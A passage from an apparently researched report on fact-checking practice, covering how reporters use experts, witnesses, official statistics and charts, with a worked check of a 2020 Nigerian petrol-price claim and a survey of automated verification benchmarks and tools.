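Finally, the reporter has to record the answer in a form that others can check. According to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers*, PolitiFact uses on-record interviews with experts to interpret data and prohibits off-record sources. Readers cannot replay a telephone call the way they can open a linked dataset, but if the article gives the expert's name, position and words, they can look the person up, and another reporter can ask the same question. Before publication, editors also check whether the outside information, including the expert's, is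 correct and whether the article considers all sides.

### A fact-check that turned on experts

*And That's a Fact*, a critique of how fact-checkers see their role, describes a Danish case from 2018 that shows what experts can add to a document. The Danish government had put Vollsmose, a residential area beside the city of Odense, on what it then called its "ghetto list", which used figures for employment, crime, income and education. A local police chief said that integration in Vollsmose was progressing, and the force supported this with a report evaluating its own work. In eight of the area's nine parts, the crime rate was lower than in Odense.

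Detektor, a fact-checking programme at the Danish broadcaster DR, accused the police of distortion and cherry-picking and cited other experts who held the opposite view.

The police figures could all have been correct without supporting the claim. An area can have low crime and still have high unemployment or poor schooling, both of which counted towards the list. Headway also means improvement over time, which a comparison with the city next door does not show. A specialist in integration can quickly spot gaps like these and explain which figures would fill them, while a police force evaluating itself has little reason to mention them.

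The experts could not measure integration, because there is no agreed way to do so. As *And That's a Fact* (2024) points out, readers of the check still did not know whether integration was succeeding. They had the police chief's judgment and the experts' opposing one. An expert's reasons are therefore more useful to a fact-check than the conclusion, because readers can consider the point that crime is one measure among four without deciding whom to trust.

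### Requests to officials

An official may have made the claim being checked, or may work for the institution that holds the figure. PolitiFact tells reporters to independently verify whatever a campaign or elected official says in reply to an enquiry, according to rules that WRAL, a North Carolina television station, published in *Our on-the-record sourcing*. Reporters can use the reply as a lead, but they still need the record behind it.

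When an official's institution holds unpublished data, the fact-checker has to ask for it. The Slovenian fact-checker said that if a figure was not in a free online database, "we have to ask some public institution to get us the data". Officials and press offices are often slow to respond, which Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees attributed to officials choosing their public statements very carefully. A British fact-checker could wait a few days even when his story was not critical and he only wanted a press office to explain its own statistics.

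Interviewees said that slow officials and busy experts were among the causes of long checks. A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan said that most checks took two or three days, the simplest an hour, and a very difficult one a month or more.

Some officials avoid fact-checkers. One interviewee said that enquiries had led some government officials to communicate less with journalists and fact-checkers, and in some countries officials spoke only to pro-government journalists. Fact-checkers in Africa and Asia found this harder to work around because their governments publish less data. Some independent organisations in less developed countries therefore chose only claims they could check with open sources. A government that publishes little and answers slowly may escape some scrutiny as a result, and counts of its false claims will leave out any that went unchecked.

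Fact-checkers also have to decide how to interpret silence. Buholcs's interviewees placed the burden of proof on the claimant. If the claimant offers no reliable evidence and the fact-checkers can't find any either, there is a good chance the claim is untrue. But an unanswered email is weak evidence by itself, since a press office may just as easily ignore a question about a true statement. When Micallef and colleagues' interviewees cannot settle a claim that matters to their audience, they publish a report that explains what they tried and why it failed.

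### Witnesses

A witness is harder to replace than an expert, because other people share the expert's training but few others were present at the event. Micallef and colleagues' interviewees counted witnesses as primary sources, along with reporters who had quoted them, although a reporter's article is technically a secondary source. The interviewees verified these people much as journalists verify any source. For a witness, this means establishing that she was present, separating what she saw from what others told her, and comparing her account with other accounts and with dated pictures.

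Two months after the police check, Detektor examined a television news segment that showed how testimony can mislead. The segment used interviews with 11 Somali women from Vollsmose to claim that integration had failed. The women had lived in Denmark for several years but apparently did not respond when the reporter asked about their Danish. Detektor challenged the station's news director on both the interview technique and the generalisation.

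The women could have been reliable witnesses to their own language skills, but their silence was much harder to interpret. A person may say nothing to a television reporter because she is nervous or distrustful, or because she did not understand the question. Even if all 11 spoke no Danish, nobody had chosen them to represent the area. The segment used their behaviour on camera to support a claim about a whole population, and that claim would have needed a survey.

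### Whom fact-checkers cite

Fact-checkers consult people more when checking claims by public figures than when checking online rumours. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Decoding Correction Strategies*, sorted the methods in 3,154 articles, from 23 organisations in eight European and Latin American countries, into 17 techniques. For public figures' claims, fact-checkers frequently asked experts to arbitrate and contacted the source directly. For online rumours, they more often traced the origin of the material, used forensic analysis or pointed to visible signs of manipulation.

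This is partly because fact-checkers have no press office to call about an anonymous rumour. In Cazzamatta's separate study of 860 articles that four news agencies published in 2022, online rumours made up between 90% and 100% of the output of Reuters, AFP and the Spanish agency EFE, but not of the German agency dpa. If one of these agencies quotes fewer experts than a political fact-checker does, the difference may reflect its choice of claims more than its standards.

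Practice also varies by country. In *Redefining objectivity*, Cazzamatta found that German and British organisations mostly combined documents, statements and forensic tools in the same article, while Spanish ones used digital forensic evidence heavily.

These counts measure how often fact-checkers use people's statements. To test for bias, researchers would also need to know at least each expert's affiliation and known position on the issue, and whom the fact-checkers contacted but left out. Published articles seldom reveal the omissions. For example, an article may quote two economists who agree without mentioning that the reporter called four others.

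### Whether the choice of expert decides the verdict

Critics argue that a fact-checker who wants a particular verdict can find an expert to support it. The blogger Gurwinder, in *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checkers*, cites a joke known as Gibson's law, that for every PhD there is an equal and opposite PhD. His example is from 2020, when the American broadcaster NBC checked Donald Trump's claim that a COVID-19 vaccine would be available by the end of the year. NBC's experts thought this would take a miracle, but the vaccine arrived in December.

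The experts were wrong, but the larger mistake was to fact-check a forecast, because the vaccine claim could not be checked in 2020 whichever experts were consulted. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, had already objected to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events had happened.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, makes a more serious version of this criticism. Its *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025) accuses fact-checkers of "laundering expert opinion into fact". The main example is a July 2025 check in which the American site FactCheck.org called Trump's justification for higher tariffs on European goods misleading. According to AEI, the evidence was one economist's remark and vague references to unnamed experts. AEI wants fact-checkers to check only claims that objective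 evidence can settle, such as the size of the federal budget surplus.

The complaint about thin sourcing is fair where fact-checkers don't name their experts, because readers then cannot assess them. But the proposed restriction could exclude too much. Whether an environmental figure is realistic has a right answer, and a journalist without training may be able to find it only by asking people who know the field. By contrast, economists' views on the effects of a tariff depend on models and assumptions that economists disagree about.

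Michelle Amazeen defended fact-checkers against Uscinski and Butler in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argued that their sample included organisations that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, so they could not blame the faults they found on fact-checking itself. She also pointed to agreement between fact-checking organisations as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as well.

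Uscinski's point applies especially to experts. Fact-checkers find experts partly through earlier fact-checks, as Holan recommends, so two organisations may reach the same verdict because they called the same professor. Their agreement then reflects only one expert's opinion. *And That's a Fact* also cites a 2018 study by Lim, which found that fact-checkers agreed more on outright falsehoods and obvious truths than on other claims. Experts are least necessary for such clear-cut claims, so agreement is the weakest evidence for the claims where the choice of expert matters most.

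A better reply to the critics comes from *Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnographic account of professional fact-checkers, which argues that they establish facts largely by seeing how well different pieces of evidence fit together. On this view, an expert's statement is one piece among several. If it fits the official data, the original document and the views of someone who usually disagrees, replacing the expert should not change the verdict. If the verdict would change, the fact-checker has reported an opinion and should label it as one. Editors can use this as a test, which the tariff check, as AEI describes it, would probably fail.

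### Published opinions, new questions and simulated experts

Software can do some of this work, but it helps to distinguish three tasks that look similar because each can produce a paragraph of expert-sounding text.

An LLM agent can find what experts have already published, because the places where PolitiFact looks for experts are mostly open to it. It can read university pages and earlier fact-checks, list people who have written on a subject, and look for their funding and past statements. It can also collect published views on both sides. The usual weakness of this evidence is that the expert was answering a different question. For instance, a climatologist's remark about global rainfall may not apply to one region, and the climatologist could quickly say so if asked. A system also has to count ten articles that quote the same professor as one opinion.

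Fact-checkers also ask people for new information. To imitate this, a system must first recognise that the available evidence does not settle the claim. Warren and colleagues consider this much harder for software than for fact-checkers, because the system must then explain what information is missing so that someone can ask an expert for it. Researchers have tested whether systems can recognise insufficient evidence, and many benchmarks include "not enough evidence" among their verdicts, but that label does not identify what is missing. A specific question would be more useful, such as how many permits a ministry issued in March, along with the name of the office that keeps the count. Systems that break a claim into questions could pass on the ones they cannot answer.

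A current language model can easily draft an enquiry and, with an email account, send it, but this saves little time because most of the delay is in waiting for a reply. A system could save some time by sending several enquiries at once and following up on those that go unanswered. But if many organisations did this, press offices would receive far more email, and some officials already respond to enquiries by talking to fact-checkers less. A live interview is harder to automate, since the useful answer often comes from an unplanned follow-up question. A witness may also want to know who will see her name before she says anything.

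The third task is having a model play the expert. A user can tell a language model to answer as an epidemiologist or to stage a debate between three economists. The answers are not testimony, though they may be excellent, and on some technical questions a strong model may be more accurate than the first professor to return a call. Testimony carries weight because a particular person knows something and is accountable for what they say. Readers can look up a real epidemiologist's record and funding, and another reporter can ask her whether she was quoted correctly, but neither check is possible with an invented one. Three invented economists also count as only one source, since the same model wrote all their lines, and their disagreement shows only that the model can write different opinions.

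The difference is greatest for facts that nobody has published. No model can report what a witness saw or what is in a ministry's unpublished files, so even a fluent answer is a guess. In 2024 or earlier, the Ukrainian journalist's colleagues tested ChatGPT with questions about public figures in Ukraine and got wrong answers. Newer models with web access would probably do much better on anything already online.

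A model's answer can still be useful as analysis. If it explains why a figure is implausible and links to the data, a fact-checker can follow the reasoning and cite the data. The fact-checker can also use a simulated expert to rehearse an interview or find weak points in a draft, then put the best objections to a real expert.

### Grade

A system can find experts, collect their published views and draft enquiries if a person checks the results. The person needs to open the cited pages, confirm that the expert was addressing the same question, and look for conflicts of interest. Checking takes much less time than starting from nothing.

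A person must question witnesses, and must interview experts and officials when the answer may need a follow-up. Software cannot find this evidence elsewhere, and someone has to vouch for what the source said and on what terms. Routine written requests for data are easier to automate, since a system can prepare them and track the replies, but a named person should approve each request before it goes out.

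## Using databases, official statistics and tables

Fact-checkers test many claims about numbers by looking for a better figure. They did this for between a fifth and a third of the text claims in AVeriTeC. Finding a figure on the right subject is usually quick. Most of the work is establishing what it counts, because two accurate figures can conflict if one covers three months and the other a whole year.

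### Testing a dataset

A fact-checker first finds out who collected the data and how. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics publishes this information for its fuel surveys. According to its *National Household Kerosene Price Watch* (2025), more than 700 staff collect prices from over 10,000 respondents and outlets across all 774 local government areas. The bureau weights the results by what households spend on fuel, and an audit team rechecks a random selection. These details help a reader judge how far to trust the national average.

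Privately compiled data need the same scrutiny. GlobalPetrolPrices.com publishes weekly fuel prices that journalists often quote, and Africa Check's *Are Nigerians buying the 22nd cheapest petrol in the world?* (2024) examined their sources. The site uses at least three independent sources per country, such as ministries and motoring associations. It covered 168 countries and left out several African ones, including Niger, so a rank of 22nd meant 22nd among the countries with data. The economist who runs the site confirmed to the reporter by email that the prices are not adjusted for income or purchasing power.

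The period an international ranking covers is often not obvious. A 2022 terrorism index placed Nigeria sixth of 163 countries, but the index weights deaths, incidents, hostages and injuries over five years, so a high rank may partly reflect earlier violence. A Nigerian security analyst advised Africa Check to examine the methodology of such rankings and whether their publishers have people in the countries they rank. The index's publisher had only one African office, in Zimbabwe.

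Errors of definition are harder to spot. President Bola Tinubu's 2025 Independence Day speech contained many accurate figures, according to an Africa Check report carried in allAfrica's *Fact or Spin?*. But Tinubu counted all exports other than crude oil as non-oil exports. That category is too broad because it includes natural gas, which comes from the oil and gas industry. The speech also put a quarterly growth rate beside annual ones.

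A presidential adviser, Tope Fasua, made a similar mistake with cattle while arguing that Nigeria's economy was worth at least $350 billion. He multiplied 30 million animals by N1 million each and counted the resulting N30 trillion towards the total. Okpi, in *'Reimagining Nigeria'*, found estimates of 16.58 million cattle for 2020 and 20.91 million for 2023. The sum would have been wrong even with better counts, because gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces in a year. It includes the meat and milk a herd yields in that year, but not the value of the whole herd.

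Statistical offices also revise their figures. In April 2014 Nigeria moved the base year of its GDP estimates from 1990 to 2010, which raised the estimate for 2013 by 89% and nearly halved the ratio of national debt to GDP. Fact-checkers therefore need to know which figures had been released when a claim was made. Someone who quoted the latest official figure at the time did not make a mistake, even if the office later revised it.

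Raw data allow a fact-checker to test a published summary, but analyzing them can introduce new errors. For example, someone who downloads individual kerosene prices and takes an unweighted average overweights areas where the surveyors visited many sellers. The bureau's weights correct for this. If the published series answers the question, using it is usually safer than calculating a new one.

### Registers, archives and closed databases

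Court, company and campaign records contain what the law requires people to file, which may not be enough to check a claim. American federal courts publish filings through a system called PACER, which requires an account and charges ten cents a page, up to three dollars for most documents. A complaint in a lawsuit proves only that someone made an allegation, but a reporter in a hurry can confuse it with a judgment, which is much stronger evidence.

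Britain's Companies House lets anyone look up a company's directors and accounts for free. The companies supply this information themselves, and until 2024 Companies House had little power to question it. The US Federal Election Commission publishes donations to candidates for federal office, but campaigns have to itemise individual donors only once those donors have given more than $200 in an election cycle. Counting the names on the list would badly understate how many people gave to a candidate who relies on small donations.

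News archives such as Nexis and Factiva show what a politician said years ago or when a statistic first appeared. Both require a subscription, which a fact-checking organisation with five employees may not be able to afford. Other data are available only on request. When Ogundipe checked a claim about oil for the Nigerian organisation Dubawa, the statistics office and the Nigeria Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which audits the country's oil and mining revenue, supplied figures directly. The claim's time span kept changing, so a published total for one period would not have covered every version.

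Software faces the same barriers. An LLM agent cannot open a subscription archive unless its user provides an account and the licence permits automated use. Free official data can also be hard to reach. Many statistical offices show figures only after a visitor picks a country and a year from menus, so search engines don't find those figures. An agent has to operate the menus or use an interface that the office provides for programs.

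### The price of petrol in Nigeria and Saudi Arabia

In a speech on 1 October 2020, Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, defended higher petrol prices by saying it made no sense for oil to be cheaper in Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia. AVeriTeC includes this claim, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues' annotators reduced to two questions asking what petrol cost in each country that month.

Buhari put the price of petrol at N161 a litre in Nigeria and N168 in Saudi Arabia, and gave higher prices for Egypt, Ghana, Niger and Chad. The FactCheckHub, part of Nigeria's International Centre for Investigative Reporting (ICIR), compared these figures with GlobalPetrolPrices.com's data for 28 September. ICIR's *October 1* gives N167.29 for Saudi Arabia and prices within about 2% of Buhari's for Egypt, Ghana and Chad. The data didn't include Niger, so the FactCheckHub did not check Buhari's figure for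 it. It rated the claim "mostly true".

The odd number on the site was Nigeria's price, N151.56. ICIR recognised it as the ex-depot price, which marketers pay before they sell to motorists. N161 was a plausible pump price, since Daily Trust reported that the regulator's range for September ran from N158.18 to N162. ICIR then inferred that the other countries' prices were most likely depot prices too.

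That inference looks wrong for Saudi Arabia. *Saudi Aramco slightly increases Fuel prices in the Kingdom for September 2020* (Shaik, 2020) lists 1.47 riyals a litre for 91-octane petrol and 1.63 riyals for 95-octane. It is a post on a blog for expatriates, a weak source, but its figures for the previous month match those in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Aramco raises domestic fuel prices* (2020). Saudi Arabia fixes its currency at 3.75 riyals to the dollar, so 1.63 riyals was about 43.5 US cents, or N168 at N386 to the dollar. That is Buhari's figure and almost exactly the site's. The site had apparently compared a Saudi retail price with a Nigerian depot price.

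The naira had more than one exchange rate. Olisah (2020), in *Exchange rate weakens at NAFEX window as dollar supply continues its decline*, reported N386 to the dollar on the official market for investors and exporters on 30 September, and N465 on the parallel market, where people trade currency outside official channels. The table repeats the comparison with both rates and both grades of Saudi petrol, using N161 as the Nigerian price.

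| Saudi grade | Naira per dollar | Saudi price per litre | Nigerian petrol was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95-octane | 386 | N168 | 4% cheaper |
| 91-octane | 386 | N151 | 6% dearer |
| 95-octane | 465 | N202 | 20% cheaper |
| 91-octane | 465 | N182 | 12% cheaper |

Buhari's numbers hold up if the comparison uses the better grade and the official rate. With the cheaper grade at the same rate, Nigerian petrol cost more than the petrol he compared it with, so the premise of his claim is false. A fact-checker would need to look up which grade Nigerian stations sold, a detail missing from both Buhari's speech and ICIR's check.

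Differences in income affect the comparison much more. Kperogi (2020), in *4 Reasons It's Stupid to Compare Nigeria's Petrol Prices with Other Countries*, put Nigeria's minimum wage at $77 a month. That is about N29,700 at the official rate, enough for 185 litres at N161. According to Tribune Online's *Fuel price comparison*, the opposition party put the Saudi minimum wage at N305,113, enough for about 1,800 litres at N168. Relative to the minimum wage, petrol was roughly ten times as expensive in Nigeria as in Saudi Arabia.

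Both wage figures come from Buhari's critics, so a fact-checker would confirm them with the two governments. The Saudi figure, which works out at about 3,000 riyals, was a minimum for Saudi citizens only. The foreign workers who did most private-sector jobs had no general minimum wage, so the figure is unsuitable for some purposes.

Economists usually adjust for living costs with purchasing power parity, a conversion rate based on what money buys in each country. The adjustment can be large. Africa Check reported in 2024 that a litre of Nigerian petrol cost N648.93, or 72 US cents at the exchange rate the price site used. At the International Monetary Fund's parity rate of N205.49 to the international dollar, the same litre cost 3.16 international dollars, so a Nigerian buying it gave up as much as an American does by spending $3.16.

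The adjustment helps only if the claim is about what people can afford. Buhari's defenders could answer that he was talking about subsidies. Countries can buy oil at the same world prices, and differences at the pump come largely from taxes and subsidies, so a lower price in Nigeria than in a much richer oil exporter suggests that the Nigerian state was giving up revenue. Nairametrics (2020) reported that two days after the speech the information minister, Lai Mohammed, insisted that nothing was wrong with the comparison.

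Organisations disagreed about the verdict. Africa Check also published a report on the speech, and CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks developed at the French institute EURECOM, records the rating for this claim as "not credible" on CIMPLE's scale. CIMPLE's topic list for the report includes purchasing power parity and the exchange rate, which may explain the difference, but it also includes Mars and nitrogen, so it is a poor guide to the report's reasoning. ICIR tested whether Buhari's prices were accurate and found that they nearly were, but the figures alone could not settle whether the gap "makes sense".

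Even the quotation needed checking, because Nairametrics printed Buhari's figure for Ghana as N362, the same as his figure for Chad, while ICIR had N326. The price site's figure of N324.93 is close to ICIR's, which suggests that Nairametrics swapped two digits. Someone who relied on that article would have blamed Buhari for the journalist's error.

### How a system checks a number

An automated system begins by splitting the claim into quantities it can look up. One AVeriTeC claim compares a health commissioner's pay with that of a governor, the vice president and Dr Anthony Fauci, so checking it requires four salaries. The system must also supply missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" cannot be checked without knowing that a Nigerian presidential candidate said it, and when.

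Next the system has to find a table, and its success depends heavily on how it words the search. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims by hand and found that Google results contained useful evidence for nine when the searches used the claim and questions written by BLOOM, a 2022 model. With the human annotators' questions, the figure would have been 16. Current models write much better questions, but a system that reasons well can still fail if a poorly worded search leads it to the wrong table.

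With a small table, a language model can read the cells directly. Official tables may have hundreds of thousands of rows, so the model writes a query instead, a short program that selects the rows it needs. For the petrol claim, a query in the common database language SQL might look like this:

```sql
SELECT country, price_naira
FROM petrol_prices
WHERE country IN ('Nigeria', 'Saudi Arabia')
  AND week = '2020-09-28';
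```

On the data ICIR used, the query returns N151.56 and N167.29. The system would then calculate the difference, 9%, compare it with the claim and conclude that petrol was cheaper in Nigeria. The query contains no mistake, but the two rows measure different things. Only somebody who knew the Nigerian depot price, or wondered why the Nigerian figure was N10 below the president's, would notice this.

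Comparing the result with the claim takes judgment too. The industrialist Aliko Dangote said in September 2024 that petrol was about 40% cheaper in Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia. *Is petrol 40% cheaper in Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia* (Aduloju, 2024) used Saudi Aramco's prices by grade and the Saudi central bank's exchange rate and found a gap of 11% to 18%, which is too far from 40% to be explained by reasonable rounding. A claim of 20% would have been harder to judge, so an automated system needs a rule for how far a claim can be from the calculated figure and still count as correct.

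When no figure exists for the exact date, a system can reason from a nearby one. Suppose someone claims that half of a population group had received a vaccine by 1 February, and the records show 33% on 31 January. Schlichtkrull and colleagues allow an annotator to conclude that a jump of 17 points in a day is unlikely.

Running code makes the arithmetic reliable and lets a person see what the system did. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test models that write statements about statistical tables, such as "most regions grew" or "no region grew". A language model writes a Python program that spells out what would make the statement true, and the computer runs it against the table. The program's results closely matched human annotators' judgments. Of the four open-weight models tested, whose files anyone can download, the largest,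 OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 2025, consistently wrote the statements most faithful to the table, without covering less of it.

The models started with a table and generated their own statements about it, which is the reverse of fact-checking. The results are still good evidence that generated code can determine whether a sentence fits a table, but they don't show whether a model would pick the right table.

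### Benchmarks for tables and numerical claims

The early benchmarks used Wikipedia tables. TabFact, from 2020, pairs about 118,000 statements with some 16,000 tables, and a system only has to determine whether the given table supports each statement. FEVEROUS, from 2021, also requires the system to find the evidence, in table cells, sentences or both. It has 87,026 claims, and its makers' system got both the evidence and the verdict right for 18% of them. Like FEVER, it takes its claims from Wikipedia sentences, so it has the same main weakness.

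QuanTemp, from 2024, uses 15,514 real numerical claims from fact-checkers, including statistics, comparisons, intervals and claims about time. The best system tested scored 58.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight. The systems from that time are well behind the models of December 2026, so the score is useful mainly as a starting point.

Numerical claims may not always be harder for automated systems to check than other claims. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* cites studies in which language models did worse on them. But the 2023 baseline built by Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored 0.17 on numerical claims and 0.10 to 0.13 on other types. Under their scoring method, a system gets credit for a verdict only if its questions and answers resemble the annotators'. Two people asked to check a petrol price will probably write similar questions, which makes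 a match more likely.

The same scoring method can give a low score to a valid choice of data. When two annotators independently checked a claim about South Africa, one recorded that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption in 2016, and the other recorded that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Either figure could help to settle the claim, but a system that found one would get little credit if it were scored against the other.

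Newer benchmarks use data closer to what fact-checkers work with. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) uses a language model to write claims that can be settled with statistics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The claims follow sentence patterns common in real fact-checked claims. This method produces far more examples than collecting real claims, but it makes every claim answerable, whereas real claimants often leave out the year or use a term that no statistical office defines.

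Other work covers particular kinds of document. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) addresses tables in research papers, and *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) addresses whether figures agree across the tables of a long document. Before quoting from a company's annual report, a fact-checker could use such a tool to check, for example, that revenue is the same in the summary and in the detailed accounts.

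The 2026 CheckThat! competition includes a task on numerical and temporal claims, with 8,000 claims in English. Its organisers aim to train better verification models with test-time scaling, which means using more computing power when the model answers. For the first time, they also score the written reasoning, which matters to fact-checkers because a model can reach the right verdict from the wrong figure.

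Changing a claim's numbers helps to expose a model that has memorised the published fact-check. If the figure is 40% in the claim and 18% in the evidence, a model that compares the two should reverse its verdict when the claim changes to 18%. *NumPert* (2025) tests models this way, and *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) shows that in October 2026 researchers were still working on the reliability of verdicts on numerical claims.

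### Linking models to official statistics

Developers have tried connecting models directly to statistical databases so that no one has to search for a table. In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, two versions of its small open model Gemma that draw on Data Commons, a Google collection of public statistics from the United Nations, census offices and similar bodies. One version writes a database question beside each statistic it states, and the software fetches the official value and shows it next to the model's own. The other fetches relevant tables first, and a larger model writes the answer from them.

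Google has since opened Data Commons to other companies' models. A server released in September 2025 lets an LLM agent query the collection through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Researchers are also building systems that work across several databases. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) cites one that was due at a workshop in January 2026.

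These connections greatly reduce the chance that a model invents a figure. But a shared collection contains only what its operators have imported, and may lag behind the latest release. It also combines series from many producers under short labels, and a label such as "unemployment rate" doesn't show whether the survey counted people who had stopped looking for work. The fact-checker still has to read the original producer's notes.

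### Wrong year, wrong denominator, wrong series

Using the wrong year can reverse a verdict. By the price site's figures, petrol cost 16% more in Nigeria than in Saudi Arabia in January 2024, after Nigeria had scrapped its subsidy. By that September, it was cheaper in Nigeria again, according to Aduloju's check. A system that checked Buhari's 2020 claim against the newest table would be using prices from the wrong year.

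A wrong denominator is harder to spot because the percentage looks normal. AVeriTeC contains the claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of a person's daily vitamin K. A cup has about 428 micrograms, which is 535% of the 80-microgram daily amount used on older American food labels. A 2016 rule raised the daily amount to 120 micrograms, so the same cup provides 357%.

In a 2023 test without web access, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo judged this claim "supported" and cited the US Department of Agriculture for figures of 535% and 338%. The department had made no such statement, and 338% contradicted the claim's own figure for vitamin A. Current models with tools are much less likely to make errors this crude, but they can still divide by the wrong total, because a query with the wrong denominator runs without an error message.

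People have mistakenly used the depot price, non-crude exports and the value of the cattle herd, sometimes with professional help, so a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a series is the right one. It helps if a system shows its query and reports the series' full name, unit, date and producer along with its answer. A second source is better still. A state company's price announcement revealed the depot price mistake, which rereading the table would not have done.

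### Grade

A system can find public datasets, query them and compare the results with a claim, provided a person checks its work. That person should open the original table and confirm that the series, period and population match the claim, which takes minutes if the system has shown its query. Once a person has confirmed those choices, a current system can do the calculation alone, because anyone can rerun the code and get the same answer.

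A person must obtain records that require a formal request or an account whose terms forbid automated use. A person must also decide what the comparison is meant to show when the claim leaves this unclear, as Buhari's did.

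## Reading charts and maps

A chart or map shows numbers as lengths, positions and colours, and it can mislead even if every number is correct. Sometimes the graphic is the claim being checked, as when a political party posts a bar chart about crime, and the fact-checker has to find out whether the impression it gives matches the data. At other times the graphic is evidence, and the fact-checker has to read a number from it to test a claim made in words.

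The table behind a graphic is usually better evidence than the graphic itself, because it gives exact values. Pictures can also distract software. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged 64.2% of claims from PolitiFact and Snopes correctly from written evidence, and 63.5% when it also saw images that the fact-checkers had used. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, fell from 62.7% to 62.0%. These drops are small, and the images were of every kind, not only charts. Some claims needed the picture, since each model scored several points higher when it was given whichever form of evidence suited each claim.

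### Checking a graphic against its data

The fact-checker starts with the chart's source line, which may lead to the original table and show what the designer left out. The dataset needs the same scrutiny as any other statistic.

The next thing to check is the axes. If two bars stand for 50 and 52 and the vertical axis starts at 48, the bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so the second looks twice the size of the first although its value is only 4% larger. In general, if the values are *a* and *b* and the axis starts at *c*, the second bar is (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*) times as tall as the first.

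| Axis starts at | Height of bar for 50 | Height of bar for 52 | Second bar looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 1.04 times as tall |
| 40 | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times as tall |
| 48 | 2 | 4 | 2 times as tall |
| 49 | 1 | 3 | 3 times as tall |

Edward Tufte, an American writer on statistical graphics, proposed dividing the change a graphic shows by the change in the data, and called the result the lie factor. If a bar chart's axis starts at 48, a rise from 50 to 52 doubles the bar's height, so the lie factor is 100% divided by 4%, or 25.

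Bars need to start at zero because readers compare their lengths, but line charts don't because readers follow the line's rise and fall. A line chart of a patient's temperature that started at zero would almost hide a fever. A fact-checker who objected to every axis that starts above zero would condemn many honest charts.

Other faults are easier to miss. For *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading, and sorted the faults into 12 kinds. Some axes run backwards, and others have evenly spaced marks for uneven values, such as 10, 20, 40 and 45. The most common fault, in 32% of the charts, was a shape whose size did not match the number printed on it. Three-dimensional effects appeared in 14% and truncated axes in 9%. Many of the charts came from websites that collect bad graphics, so these shares don't show how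 common each fault is in public debate.

Circle sizes can also mislead. If one value is double another and the designer doubles the circle's radius, its area becomes four times as large. Fact-checkers also need to check what a chart plots and in what units. A line of cumulative cases cannot fall, even when the outbreak is ending, and a rising line of prices may reflect only inflation.

A designer can mislead readers by starting a series at an unusually high or low year. A longer series can also mislead if the counting method changed. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart, based on real misuse, that makes the present wildfire risk look low by joining old records to modern ones that are not comparable. A fact-checker has to read the notes to the data to catch this.

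On maps, the fact-checker looks at how the designer divided the values into colour classes. If a map of unemployment changes colour at 5%, regions with 4.9% and 5.1% look different, while regions with 5.1% and 9.9% may look the same. Redrawing the map with different boundaries shows whether the pattern depends on them. The choice of colours also matters. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes maps with rainbow palettes, shades in no meaningful order, and shades too similar to tell apart. Large regions stand out more than small ones, even if few people live in them.

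The fact-checker can then redraw the graphic from the original data, with a suitable axis and the full period, and write a sentence stating what the published version appears to show. A sentence such as "The second value is twice the first" is easy to compare with an actual difference of 4%.

Redrawing a chart doesn't help when the chart is accurate but the argument about it is wrong. *ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of Twitter posts which found that people misled with charts mostly through their arguments, for example by picking convenient dates or treating a correlation as a cause. One chart in the paper's own collection shows Andrés Manuel López Obrador's share of the vote falling as officials counted more polling stations in Mexico's 2006 presidential election. That reading is correct, but proving fraud would take other evidence, because the order in which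 regions reported could produce the same line.

### Two arrows at a congressional hearing

In 2015, PolitiFact checked a chart about Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care. The American congressman Jason Chaffetz had shown it at a hearing that September. A pink arrow fell from 2,007,371 cancer screening and prevention services in 2006 to 935,573 in 2013. A red arrow rose from 289,750 abortions to 327,000. The arrows crossed, and the red one ended higher although its number was smaller.

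The chart had no vertical axis, and its two arrows followed different scales. In 2013 Planned Parenthood provided almost three times as many screening and prevention services as abortions, so the red arrow should have ended far below the pink one. If 2,007,371 services were drawn 10 centimetres high on a common scale starting at zero, the pink line would fall to 4.7 centimetres and the red line would rise from 1.4 to 1.6, so the two would never meet.

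PolitiFact called the chart misleading and attributed part of the fall in screening to changes in medical guidance on who needed a smear test and how often. The chart's small print named its source as Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group. Its straight arrows between two years hid the figures for the years in between. Chaffetz could fairly have said that screenings had fallen by 53% and abortions had risen by 13%, but the crossing arrows suggested that abortions had overtaken screenings.

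### ChartFC and ChartCheck

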